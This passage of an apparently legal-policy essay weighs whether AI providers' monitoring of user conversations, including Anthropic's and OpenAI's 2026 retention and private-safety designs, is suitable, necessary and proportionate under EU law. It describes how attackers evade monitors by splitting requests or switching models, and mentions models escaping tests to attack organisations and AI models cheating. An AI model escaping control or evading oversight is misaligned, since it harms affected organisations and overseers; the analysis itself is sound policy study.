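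The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police the testing phase as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both statements and reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

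The Commission's reading has some support. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, says the Act generally doesn't cover purely internal models unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. The Hugging Face break-in might meet the condition about rights, since Euronews reports that it affected customers in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, and also examines several objections. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

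No court has decided the point, but Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. The condition about individuals' rights comes from a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but can't override an article. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to attack other organisations. The Commission's best argument may be that a developer with models already on the EU market must control risks throughout their development, including risks that appear in tests of closely related versions.

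Monitoring an unreleased model in a test environment usually reveals very little about customers, because they are not using it, so a duty to do so would probably pass the proportionality test easily. Yet if the exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to impose that duty on purely experimental models. It can still press developers to monitor released models more closely, which exposes what users write.

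## Does monitoring catch enough serious misuse to count as suitable?

Anyone who orders closer monitoring must first show that it helps. Monitoring can pass this suitability test without catching most attackers. Mougan and colleagues describe the standard in EU law as a minimum level of effectiveness, and add that the authorities must pursue their aim consistently and systematically.

A court has to judge how effective a particular form of monitoring is for a particular aim. Catching propagandists doesn't show that a provider would catch someone developing a biological weapon. And if instant checks (step 2) expose an attacker, that isn't evidence that 30-day storage (step 4) is effective.

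### What the companies have caught

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes about 44 cases, depending on how linked operations are counted. Anthropic disrupted all of them, mostly by banning accounts, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies when it thought that was appropriate.

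| Type of misuse | Cases | How Anthropic found them | Limits of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | Mostly not stated | Several groups had already stolen data |
| Influence operations | 9 | Seven through its own work, two through outside tips | Some content had already reached broadcasters |
| Surveillance | 10 | Mostly not stated | At least one finished system remains in use |
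| Conventional weapons | 6 | At least four through internal investigations | One group had already built tools that work without Claude |
| Biology | 5 | One through a blocked request; the others less clear | One operator returned within days |
| Fraud | 1 | Not stated | At least 25,000 people had already talked to fake dating profiles |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities) | 7 | Account data and specialised classifiers, in general | One company switched to a second pool of accounts |

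Some of these operations were serious. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A cell in northern Yemen was writing guidance software for rockets. In Mali, a consultant was building a platform for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations.

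OpenAI's reports contain fewer cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) added seven, including a romance scam that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that had produced social media posts about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

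Google says it has disabled accounts and projects linked to misuse of its Gemini models. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines observations of Gemini use with Google's own research and evidence from break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated, so not every finding is evidence that monitoring works. In May, Google reported the first attack tool it believed someone had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google thinks finding the tool may have prevented a large attack, but it may have found the tool without monitoring Gemini users.

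### What the reports cannot show

These reports show that monitoring sometimes detects serious misuse, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases the companies missed. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are notable and new rather than typical. A company that wants customers to accept closer monitoring has a reason to publicise its successes. Anthropic (2025) may well have been right to call its safety measures "generally effective", but a court would need to know what share of attacks they stop.

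The harm the bans prevented is also hard to estimate. Most of the content in Anthropic's influence cases attracted little or no genuine interest. Anthropic attributes this partly to early detection, since it can see an operation while people are still planning it, but influence operations often fail without intervention. In the cyber cases, detection sometimes came late. One activist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets before Anthropic stopped the campaign. Banning the consultant in Mali ended his use of Claude but not the surveillance platform, which runs on the state's own computers.

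The evidence that monitoring catches serious misuse is weakest for the catastrophes that providers cite when they ask to monitor more. None of the five biology cases involved a known plan to attack anyone. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm or regard the cases as signs of an imminent threat. In May 2026, its software blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous, which led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers. That discovery was useful even without proof of a weapons programme. But in two cases about venoms and toxins, the software let most of the work through by design, because it targets known weapons and can't reliably tell whether someone is developing a drug or planning to poison people.

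The reports also reveal little about the stricter monitoring of 2026. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Those stronger models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Comparing detection before and after the 30-day rule would be more informative.

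### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model each day, and ten of those conversations are grave misuse. A detector catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations then sends 95% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones to human reviewers. These numbers are illustrative.

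| Stage | Grave misuse | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9.9 | About 100,000 |
| Left for human reviewers | 9.4 | About 1,000 |

Only about one flag in 10,000 is correct after the first check, and about one in 107 after the second. If each conversation takes ten minutes to review, 21 people working eight-hour days could read every conversation still flagged, which a large company can afford. They would catch about nine of the ten dangerous conversations, assuming they made no mistakes, but they would also read about 365,000 innocent ones a year.

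The false-flag rate matters far more here than the catch rate. Catching every case at the first check would add only one case every ten days, while lowering the false-flag rate to 0.01% would keep 90,000 conversations out of the second check. The result also depends on how common misuse is. If there were 1,000 grave cases a day instead of ten, nearly half of the conversations that reached the reviewers would be real misuse.

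The example's assumption about the second check is optimistic. The innocent conversations that reach it already look suspicious, such as a virologist's questions about a dangerous virus, so it may misjudge them too. If it wrongly sent 10% of them to reviewers, the reviewers would face 10,000 innocent conversations a day. On the other hand, the example treats every conversation separately. An operation that lasts for weeks gives the provider many chances to notice it, and some misuse only becomes visible across many requests.

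Published figures for real safeguards are similar in size. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of its classifiers against weapons-related requests led Claude to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, it reported that a newer version refused 0.05%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 380,000 and 50,000 daily refusals. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a refusal doesn't necessarily send a conversation to a human reviewer and some refusals are presumably correct.

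Reducing false alarms can also cause a monitor to miss more cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating by AI models, to reduce false alarms. It warned that the monitor might still miss some cheating and treated its counts of cheating as minimums.

For AI monitoring, the base-rate calculation supports a narrower conclusion than the one Duroy and Scheinin draw about searching everyone's traffic for terrorists. A system that finds nine out of ten dangerous conversations contributes to its aim, however many false flags it raises. The intrusion on innocent people whose conversations reviewers read belongs in the balancing stage. The European Court of Human Rights likewise accepted that Hungary's integrity tests could work, although few of them led to proceedings.

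False flags do become a problem for suitability when there are too many to examine. If the provider in the example only had the staff to read 100 of the roughly 1,000 flagged conversations a day, chosen at random, it would find about one dangerous conversation instead of nine. A law that required providers to scan every conversation might therefore do very little to catch serious misuse if they left most flags unread.

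### Can misusers simply go elsewhere?

If everyone monitoring is meant to catch switched to open-weight models, which run without a provider watching, monitoring would expose everyone else's conversations without catching any serious misuse.

There is evidence that some people turn to other models when one refuses to help them. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found that the wider operation also used Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. Others move between commercial services. In the virus case, the platform's operators sent a competitor's model requests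 that Claude would refuse.

Yet many people keep using monitored models when they have alternatives. Two Chinese influence operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used American AI to criticise the American AI industry, and the company could not say why. Security Affairs, a news site reporting on Google's findings, says most malicious groups rely on established services because they can't build their own models. That explains only part of their behaviour, since they could use an open model without building one. Convenience and quality probably matter more. One criminal group in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, which suggests that some attackers will work hard to get access to the strongest models.

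Pushing someone towards a weaker model can also reduce the danger. A researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the most dangerous subjects on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on models from its weakest class. The company estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

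Monitoring a frontier model can delay misuse of a particular dangerous ability until an open-weight model has the same ability. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare treatments. Afterwards, monitoring mainly catches people who are careless or don't know about the alternatives. A court could still consider the measure suitable, but the benefit it later weighed against users' privacy would be much smaller.

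Distillation could shorten the delay. According to Anthropic, a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic therefore has a public safety reason to monitor for distillation, as well as a commercial one. A court would need to separate the two, since protecting a company's lead over its competitors is a weaker reason to read users' messages. So far the monitoring has at best slowed distillation, since Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges in a campaign it attributes to Alibaba.

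### Will monitoring keep working?

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, monitoring that is suitable today may not be suitable for the next generation of models.

The problem is probably most serious for monitors that watch what a model does on its own. People who want help with an attack still have to tell the model something about what they want, and software can examine what they say. But if an agent can carry out a complex operation after one vague instruction, the user's words will reveal less, and the provider will have to rely more on watching the agent.

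Safeguards can improve too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Longer attempts should give a provider more opportunity to notice an attacker, although the institute measured resistance to attack, not detection. Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and expand what it monitors for.

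### When a measure would fail

Courts seldom reject a measure as unsuitable, and monitoring in general would very likely pass. A particular monitoring step is more likely to fail, because its defender must show that it adds something. If a provider began storing every exchange for 30 days and found no serious misuse that its instant checks had missed, the case for storage would be weak.

When a kind of misuse is very rare, finding no cases of it is weak evidence about whether monitoring works. Suppose one person every ten years seriously tries to use a model to build a biological weapon. Even a perfect detector would have about a 90% chance of finding nobody in a given year. Providers can get better evidence from tests in which specialists pose as attackers and the monitoring staff don't know which conversations are part of the test. If a new monitoring step found no more of these planted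 cases than the old one, a court would have good grounds to call it unsuitable.

A measure could also fail the suitability test because of its exemptions. After Anthropic banned the operator of the platform in the virus case, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Instant checks can still work without stored data, but a rule that required storage to detect misuse would not pursue its aim consistently if it exempted the channels that serious misusers prefer. Closing the exemption would make the rule more effective but would also extend storage to the hospitals, law firms and other customers that had good reasons to avoid it.

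## Is there a less intrusive form of monitoring that works as well?

Monitoring that catches some serious misuse must still pass the necessity test, which it fails if a less intrusive form would work as well. If two systems catch the same attackers, the one that exposes more private messages fails the test.

The test is weakest where it requires a less intrusive measure to work "as well", because such a measure is rarely exactly as effective. Software that can search a month of everyone's messages will probably catch at least one attacker whom a lighter check misses, so a government or company that insists on equal effectiveness can defend almost any monitoring.

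In Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered how well a less intrusive alternative must work. Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and kept the photographs in a database to prevent identity fraud. Members of a religious colony believed that the Bible forbade them to be photographed, and asked for licences without photographs. The majority held that an alternative need not achieve the aim to exactly the same degree. It also warned judges not to accept an unrealistically precise definition of the aim, because such a definition would protect a law from review. The court still upheld the requirement, by four votes to three, because exemptions would have left gaps in the database.

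How the aim is defined matters just as much for AI. If a provider says it wants its analysts to investigate attacks that span several requests, only a system that lets analysts read messages will achieve that. If the aim is to prevent serious misuse, blocking dangerous requests or restricting who can use the model might also work. A court would probably prefer the wider definition, since the public's interest is in being safe from attacks, however the provider stops them.

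### Comparing burden and effectiveness

Mougan and colleagues make this comparison more exact with a method they developed for tests of a model's dangerous abilities. They plot each option's effectiveness against its burden. An option is necessary for the effectiveness it achieves if no other option is at least as effective at a lower burden. The options that meet this condition form a line called the Pareto frontier. The necessity test removes all other options, and balancing then selects one from the frontier.

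In a comparison of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, no test was both less burdensome and more informative than another. The regulator could therefore start with the lightest, HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the code that contains planted flaws. A model that can't exploit a flaw that has been pointed out to it is unlikely to find one by itself. The regulator would demand BountyBench or CyberGym only if the results suggested a higher risk. BountyBench requires testers to set up and connect several systems, while CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive.

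The paper also discusses what it means for one option to work "as well" as another. Effectiveness has several dimensions, and every measurement of it is uncertain. If the remaining differences between two options are negligible, evaluators can treat the options as equally effective, and only the less burdensome one is necessary. Deciding which differences are negligible requires both evidence and a value judgment.

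Suppose specialists tested four monitoring designs by planting 100 attacks in the traffic of each. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Attacks caught | Result of the necessity test |
|---|---|---|
| Instant checks, nothing stored (step 2) | 60 | Passes, because nothing milder catches as many |
| Analysis across exchanges under the customer's keys (step 3) | 85 | Passes |
| Provider storage with automated review (step 4) | 85 | Fails, because step 3 catches as many and exposes less |
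| Provider storage with human review (steps 4 and 5) | 90 | Passes only if the five extra catches are real and important |

A difference of five could easily be due to chance. Testers would need roughly 700 planted attacks for each design to distinguish a system that catches 85% of attacks from one that catches 90%. The kind of attack also matters, since five more missed attempts to make a weapon would be worse than five more missed spam campaigns, which might be negligible.

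The method is harder to apply to monitoring, which affects many people and may protect one group at another's expense. Starting with the lightest form of monitoring is also less reliable. An attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking requests can pass every instant check, so passing doesn't rule out an attack the way a model's failure on an easy test rules out a dangerous ability. Providers used this argument in 2026 to justify storing their customers' messages.

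### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule on 9 June with two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable, the version for general use, shares Mythos's underlying model but has additional safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic called the rule a conservative approach, meant partly to expose espionage and extortion campaigns. Organisations with zero data retention could keep it for older models.

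In an August risk report, Anthropic called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger but did not follow its example. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, its form of step 3. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may reveal an attack. The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over dissatisfied Anthropic customers, according to The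 Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required data in their own cloud storage (relayed in Popular AI (2026), *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Until the system was ready, Anthropic would give eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models.

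Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At that level, with the right tools and access, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still offered zero data retention for Astra to eligible API customers, subject to approval.

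OpenAI's Private Safety Processing began rolling out in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. According to the article's description of OpenAI's technical guide, the system stores an exchange if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It then encrypts the prompt and output and places them in the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.

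By late November, both alternatives were in use. OpenAI documents Private Safety Processing for API customers and refers them to an appendix of its technical white paper, so the paper it promised for September has appeared. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* on 23 November that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and outputs on their own servers. By default, Anthropic still stores them for at least 30 days. Its zero-retention offer remains temporary and covers only the Fable models, mainly for a company's internal applications.

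| Design | Who holds the stored text | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff can see | Who reviews flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Eligible customers can add their own | Flagged conversations, with each access logged | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | OpenAI's key alone is not enough if the customer adds its own | Category and severity of an alert | The customer |
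| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with storage at OpenAI | OpenAI | The customer, in the version previewed in August | Category and severity of an alert, and text only if the law requires it | The customer, using its own records |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer, if it chooses | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The customer |

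The two companies' practices differ less than the announcements in August suggested. OpenAI also keeps API customers' exchanges for up to 30 days unless it has approved the customer for zero data retention. It can withdraw that approval for particular models and customers after giving written notice. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may then store exchanges that its classifiers flag and let its staff read them, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI applies this power to specific customers, while Anthropic began with a rule for every customer of a model.

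### Was storage by the provider necessary?

Popular AI distinguishes between where a mandatory copy is kept and whether it must exist at all. The events of 2026 provide fairly strong evidence on the first question. Anthropic describes its new system as combining the privacy of zero data retention with the safety of monitoring across time and accounts. If that is true, the system is less intrusive and works as well for customers who can use it, and Anthropic could no longer justify holding those customers' messages itself.

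The June rule may still have been necessary when it took effect, because an alternative has to be realistically available and Anthropic announced its own only twelve weeks later. A court might accept a short period of more intrusive monitoring while a provider builds something milder. But it could ask why the provider didn't delay the rule or start with a temporary exemption. Anthropic granted such an exemption only after customers objected and a competitor announced a different approach.

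It is less clear whether a copy must exist. Anthropic maintained that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it was not sufficient, but it did so in the same announcement that introduced the interim arrangement. A provider that waives a safeguard for months will find it hard to call it indispensable for the same customers. Its best answer is that these customers present less risk. It has contracts with them, limits most of them to internal applications, keeps its instant checks running and can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. On this view, storage may be necessary for unknown customers but not for an established bank. However, Anthropic also wants to detect stolen credentials, which could include a bank's.

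Commercial pressure makes the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic may have found a system that detects just as much, or accepted weaker detection to avoid losing customers. OpenAI had an incentive to present its system as equally safe. No published test appears to compare the designs on the same attacks, and their results could differ because they store different data. Anthropic's new system analyses a rolling window of traffic, while OpenAI's stores only exchanges that a classifier refers or the sampling policy selects. If an attacker sent 200 requests that all looked harmless, and OpenAI's system sampled 1% of traffic, sampling would store two of them on average. That would rarely be enough to reveal the plan unless the classifier referred many of the others.

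OpenAI's design stores fewer innocent exchanges, which data protection law favours. OpenAI's system could therefore be less intrusive while Anthropic's detects more, in which case the necessity test would eliminate neither.

### When the provider's staff can't read flagged messages

The most serious loss occurs when the customer is the attacker. If flags go to the customer's security team, a front company set up to misuse the model learns that its misuse has been noticed. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act. Anthropic states that its enforcement systems still apply to customers with zero data retention. Both companies can therefore close an account without reading the text, but they will find it harder to tell an attacker from a security firm testing its clients' defences.

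Investigators also learn from what they read. Anthropic's reports on misuse describe attackers' methods in detail, and the company has used past cases to improve its classifiers. Investigators can learn little from an alert that contains only a category and a severity. Patterns across customers may also be harder to see if each customer's messages are stored separately under separate keys. And if a system stores only selected exchanges, investigators can't search the rest when someone discovers a new kind of attack.

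Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers this a disagreement about evidence. In an interview relayed by CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thinks OpenAI's system is feasible but hard to verify. He also warns businesses that it gives them no forensic record and leaves the investigating to them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* likewise concludes that customers using Anthropic's system must find staff to deal with the alerts.

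For some kinds of misuse, review by the customer may work better. A bank's security team can ask an engineer whether he sent a strange series of requests at three in the morning, and it knows whether the bank has ordered a test of its own network, while an outside reviewer would have to guess. Customer review therefore suits cases of stolen passwords and disloyal employees, but it works badly when the company itself is dishonest. A provider could send flags to customers it has vetted and use its own reviewers for the others.

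Software has to decrypt a message, at least briefly, to analyse it, so customers also need a reason to believe that nobody at the provider can read their messages. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on private infrastructure at OpenAI, proposes technical guarantees of this. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A program that was safe when customers checked it might behave differently after an update.

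### Why consumers were left out

None of these alternatives is available to people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a personal account. Axios reports that OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers and did not change the settings of its consumer plans. Anthropic already stored conversations on its personal plans.

There are practical reasons for the difference. A business has cloud storage, encryption keys and a security team, while most individuals have none of these. A flag about an individual would go straight to the suspect, with no colleague to review it. Consumers also expect to find their old conversations in the app, so someone has to store them. And a provider usually knows less about a person who signed up with an email address than about a bank with a negotiated contract.

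Bargaining power probably played a part too. Regulated firms could refuse to buy the new models, and Anthropic redesigned its system with those firms. An individual who dislikes the terms has little influence. But the necessity test doesn't depend on bargaining power. Under the GDPR, a consumer's health data deserve at least as much protection as a company's trade secrets, so a regulator could ask which parts of the business systems would also work for consumers.

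Some less intrusive forms of monitoring would probably work for consumer services. A provider could run its safety analysis only on flagged or sampled conversations, keep the rest just for the user's own chat history, and let staff open a conversation only after a second automated check. Consumers might not have to manage their own encryption keys. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, processes requests from ordinary phone owners on servers that Apple designed so that its own staff can't see the data. It keeps nothing after answering, so it doesn't solve the problem of detecting patterns over time, but it shows that such protection need not be limited to businesses.

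### Summaries, scores and access limits

Providers can also look for patterns without showing anyone individual conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model first notes the topic and other features of each conversation. Clio then groups similar conversations, writes a description of each group that omits private details, and drops groups that are too small. Analysts read the descriptions. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that was producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

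For misuse on that scale, Clio may be an alternative to reading messages, at least until the provider wants to act against particular accounts. It is much weaker against rare dangers, because the minimum group size that protects an individual's privacy also hides a lone attacker. Someone planning a biological attack may not resemble enough other users to form a group.

Developers can also monitor the model's internal activity. While a model processes a prompt, it produces large sets of numbers, and developers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them that accompany dangerous requests. The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 use a probe to screen traffic with little compute, and a stronger classifier examines whatever looks suspicious. A probe can work instantly without storing any data, so it improves step 2 without making it more intrusive.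 This matters for the necessity test because better instant checks reduce the number of attacks that only storage would catch.

A provider could go further and keep the probe's scores for 30 days while deleting the text. A rising series of scores might expose an attacker who keeps testing the safeguards. In Houze's example, though, the scores could show only that a user asked two slightly suspicious questions, not that both concerned the same company's network. CBINEWS quotes Gogia as saying that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and that what it needs to retain depends on the attack.

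Restricting access could make some monitoring unnecessary. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to make their software more secure. A provider that knows and trusts every customer has less reason to search their messages, and people who can't use the model don't have their prompts monitored. However, Anthropic has combined restricted access with monitoring. Only approved partners may use the later Mythos models, but the 30-day rule still applies to those models, and the temporary zero-retention offer does not. The company may think that the strongest models need both safeguards, since a trusted partner can be hacked or employ someone dishonest.

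Access limits exclude students, small companies and independent researchers who would have used the model lawfully, and they require the provider to check the identity of everyone it admits (step 6). The necessity test works best when two measures restrict the same right for the same people. A court can't easily use it to decide whether losing access to a useful tool is milder than having software search one's messages, so the court would have to leave that comparison to balancing.

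A compromise is to restrict only the dangerous abilities. Fable and Mythos share a model, but Fable has additional safeguards that limit what the general public can do with it. If refusals worked reliably, most users could have both access and light monitoring. OpenAI appears to rely partly on this approach for Astra. It trained Astra to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and added automated checks that block harmful answers. But refusals also affect legitimate work, and attackers keep finding ways around them, so both providers also want to look for patterns.

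### Does it matter if only a machine reads the messages?

The milder designs of 2026 mostly limit which people can read a message, but software still analyses it. If automated reading did not intrude on privacy, these systems would solve most of the problem.

One argument for that view is that a program doesn't gossip, feel curiosity or recognise a neighbour's name. Illinois v. Caballes (2005) offers some support for it. The US Supreme Court held that police didn't conduct a search when a trained dog sniffed a lawfully stopped car, because the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in those. An alert that contained only proof of a crime might be similar. But asking how a virus spreads is usually lawful, so a flag for "biology", unlike the dog's sniff, reveals something about innocent people such as researchers.

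European courts have held that an intrusion can begin before a person looks at the data. The European Court of Human Rights treats automated searching as an interference in itself, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has found that software can make an intrusion more serious. In their framework for British security agencies, Janjeva and colleagues likewise treat human inspection as only one of several factors in intrusion.

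That approach suits AI monitoring, because automated reading can have consequences without any human involvement. Software can close an account or mark someone as dangerous in a record that lasts for years. People may also avoid asking about an illness or an unpopular political idea if they know a system evaluates every question. On the other hand, an instant check that finds nothing, stores nothing and affects nobody is about the slightest interference possible. Keeping the provider's staff from reading messages therefore makes monitoring less intrusive, but the provider still has to show that the automated analysis is necessary.

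Who reads the conversations also matters. An employee who asked a work chatbot about depression or a pay dispute might prefer an unknown reviewer at Anthropic to her own company's security team. If only the provider's access were counted, the new systems would seem less intrusive for everyone, but they could be more intrusive for some employees. A court could require the employer to keep security alerts separate from personnel matters before accepting such a system as the less intrusive alternative.

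## How can privacy be weighed against a grave but uncertain risk?

When several forms of monitoring pass the necessity test, the next step is to weigh whether the benefit of each justifies the loss of privacy. This is hard when the loss is certain but the benefit is not. A provider that stores every prompt for 30 days definitely intrudes on its users' privacy, but nobody knows whether any of them would otherwise have used the model to build a biological weapon.

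### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy developed the best-known account of how judges can rationally balance competing rights and principles. His *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important the competing one must be. He argues that judges already follow this rule without using numbers. For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered compulsory health warnings a minor interference with tobacco companies' freedom to do business. The health risks of smoking were great, so it was an easy decision against the companies.

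The rule also works where the interests at stake can't be measured in money. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" was one of a series of jokes about famous people's names and did him moderate harm at most, so it could not justify damages. "Cripple" humiliated him, which was as serious as the interference with the magazine's freedom, and the Court ruled for him on that point.

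Alexy turned this reasoning into a formula with three factors on each side:

- The seriousness of the interference is 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). On the other side, the same scale measures the harm that would follow if the state did not interfere.
- The abstract weight is the importance of a right or aim in general, before anyone looks at the case. It uses the same scale. Life, for instance, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
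- The reliability of the evidence is 1 if the factual assumptions are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

For monitoring, the formula looks like this:

Weight of privacy = (seriousness of the intrusion × abstract weight of privacy × reliability) ÷ (seriousness of the harm prevented × abstract weight of safety × reliability)

If the result is above 1, privacy prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, safety prevails. If it is exactly 1, the constitution does not resolve the tie, so the legislature may decide either way.

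### Two monitoring designs compared

Suppose a law requires AI providers to store every exchange and have their staff review whatever the software flags (steps 4 and 5). The law aims to prevent an attack that could kill thousands of people. If privacy and safety have equal abstract weights, the weights cancel out. Storage with human review is arguably a serious interference, and it will certainly happen, so privacy scores 4 × 1 = 4. The attack would be a grave harm but is only plausible, so safety scores 4 × 1/2 = 2. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, so the law fails.

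A milder law might require only automated analysis under the customer's own encryption keys (step 3). If that is a moderate interference, privacy scores 2 × 1 = 2. The danger still scores 2, so the two tie, and a court following Alexy would accept Parliament's decision whether it passed the law or rejected it.

Alexy applies the same arithmetic to the Federal Constitutional Court's decision to uphold Germany's ban on cannabis. The Court found the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers merely "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. Even with the highest score for seriousness, 4, the dangers would weigh only 4 × 1/2 = 2. Because the Court upheld the ban, Alexy concludes that it must have considered the ban at most a moderate interference with liberty, which scores 2.

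The table shows how the result changes with the evidence, again assuming equal abstract weights and a grave harm.

| Intrusion | Evidence of the danger is certain | Evidence is plausible | Evidence is not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (4) | Tie | Privacy prevails | Privacy prevails |
| Moderate (2) | Safety prevails | Tie | Privacy prevails |
| Light (1) | Safety prevails | Safety prevails | Tie |

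Better evidence can therefore justify closer monitoring even if the possible harm stays the same. But the evidence has to cover every link between the model and the harm. A laboratory test may prove that a model can help with an attack, but not that anyone wants to carry one out or that storing prompts would stop them. There is some evidence of all three for cyberattacks, since providers have caught espionage groups using their models. The possible harm from biological weapons is greater, but the evidence of intent is much weaker.

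The results also depend on inputs that the formula doesn't supply. If life has an abstract weight of 4 and privacy only 2, the stricter law ties (8 against 8) instead of failing. A government could also argue that storage with human review is only a moderate intrusion for most users, because nobody will ever open their messages. Accepting that argument would also produce a tie, even with the original weights.

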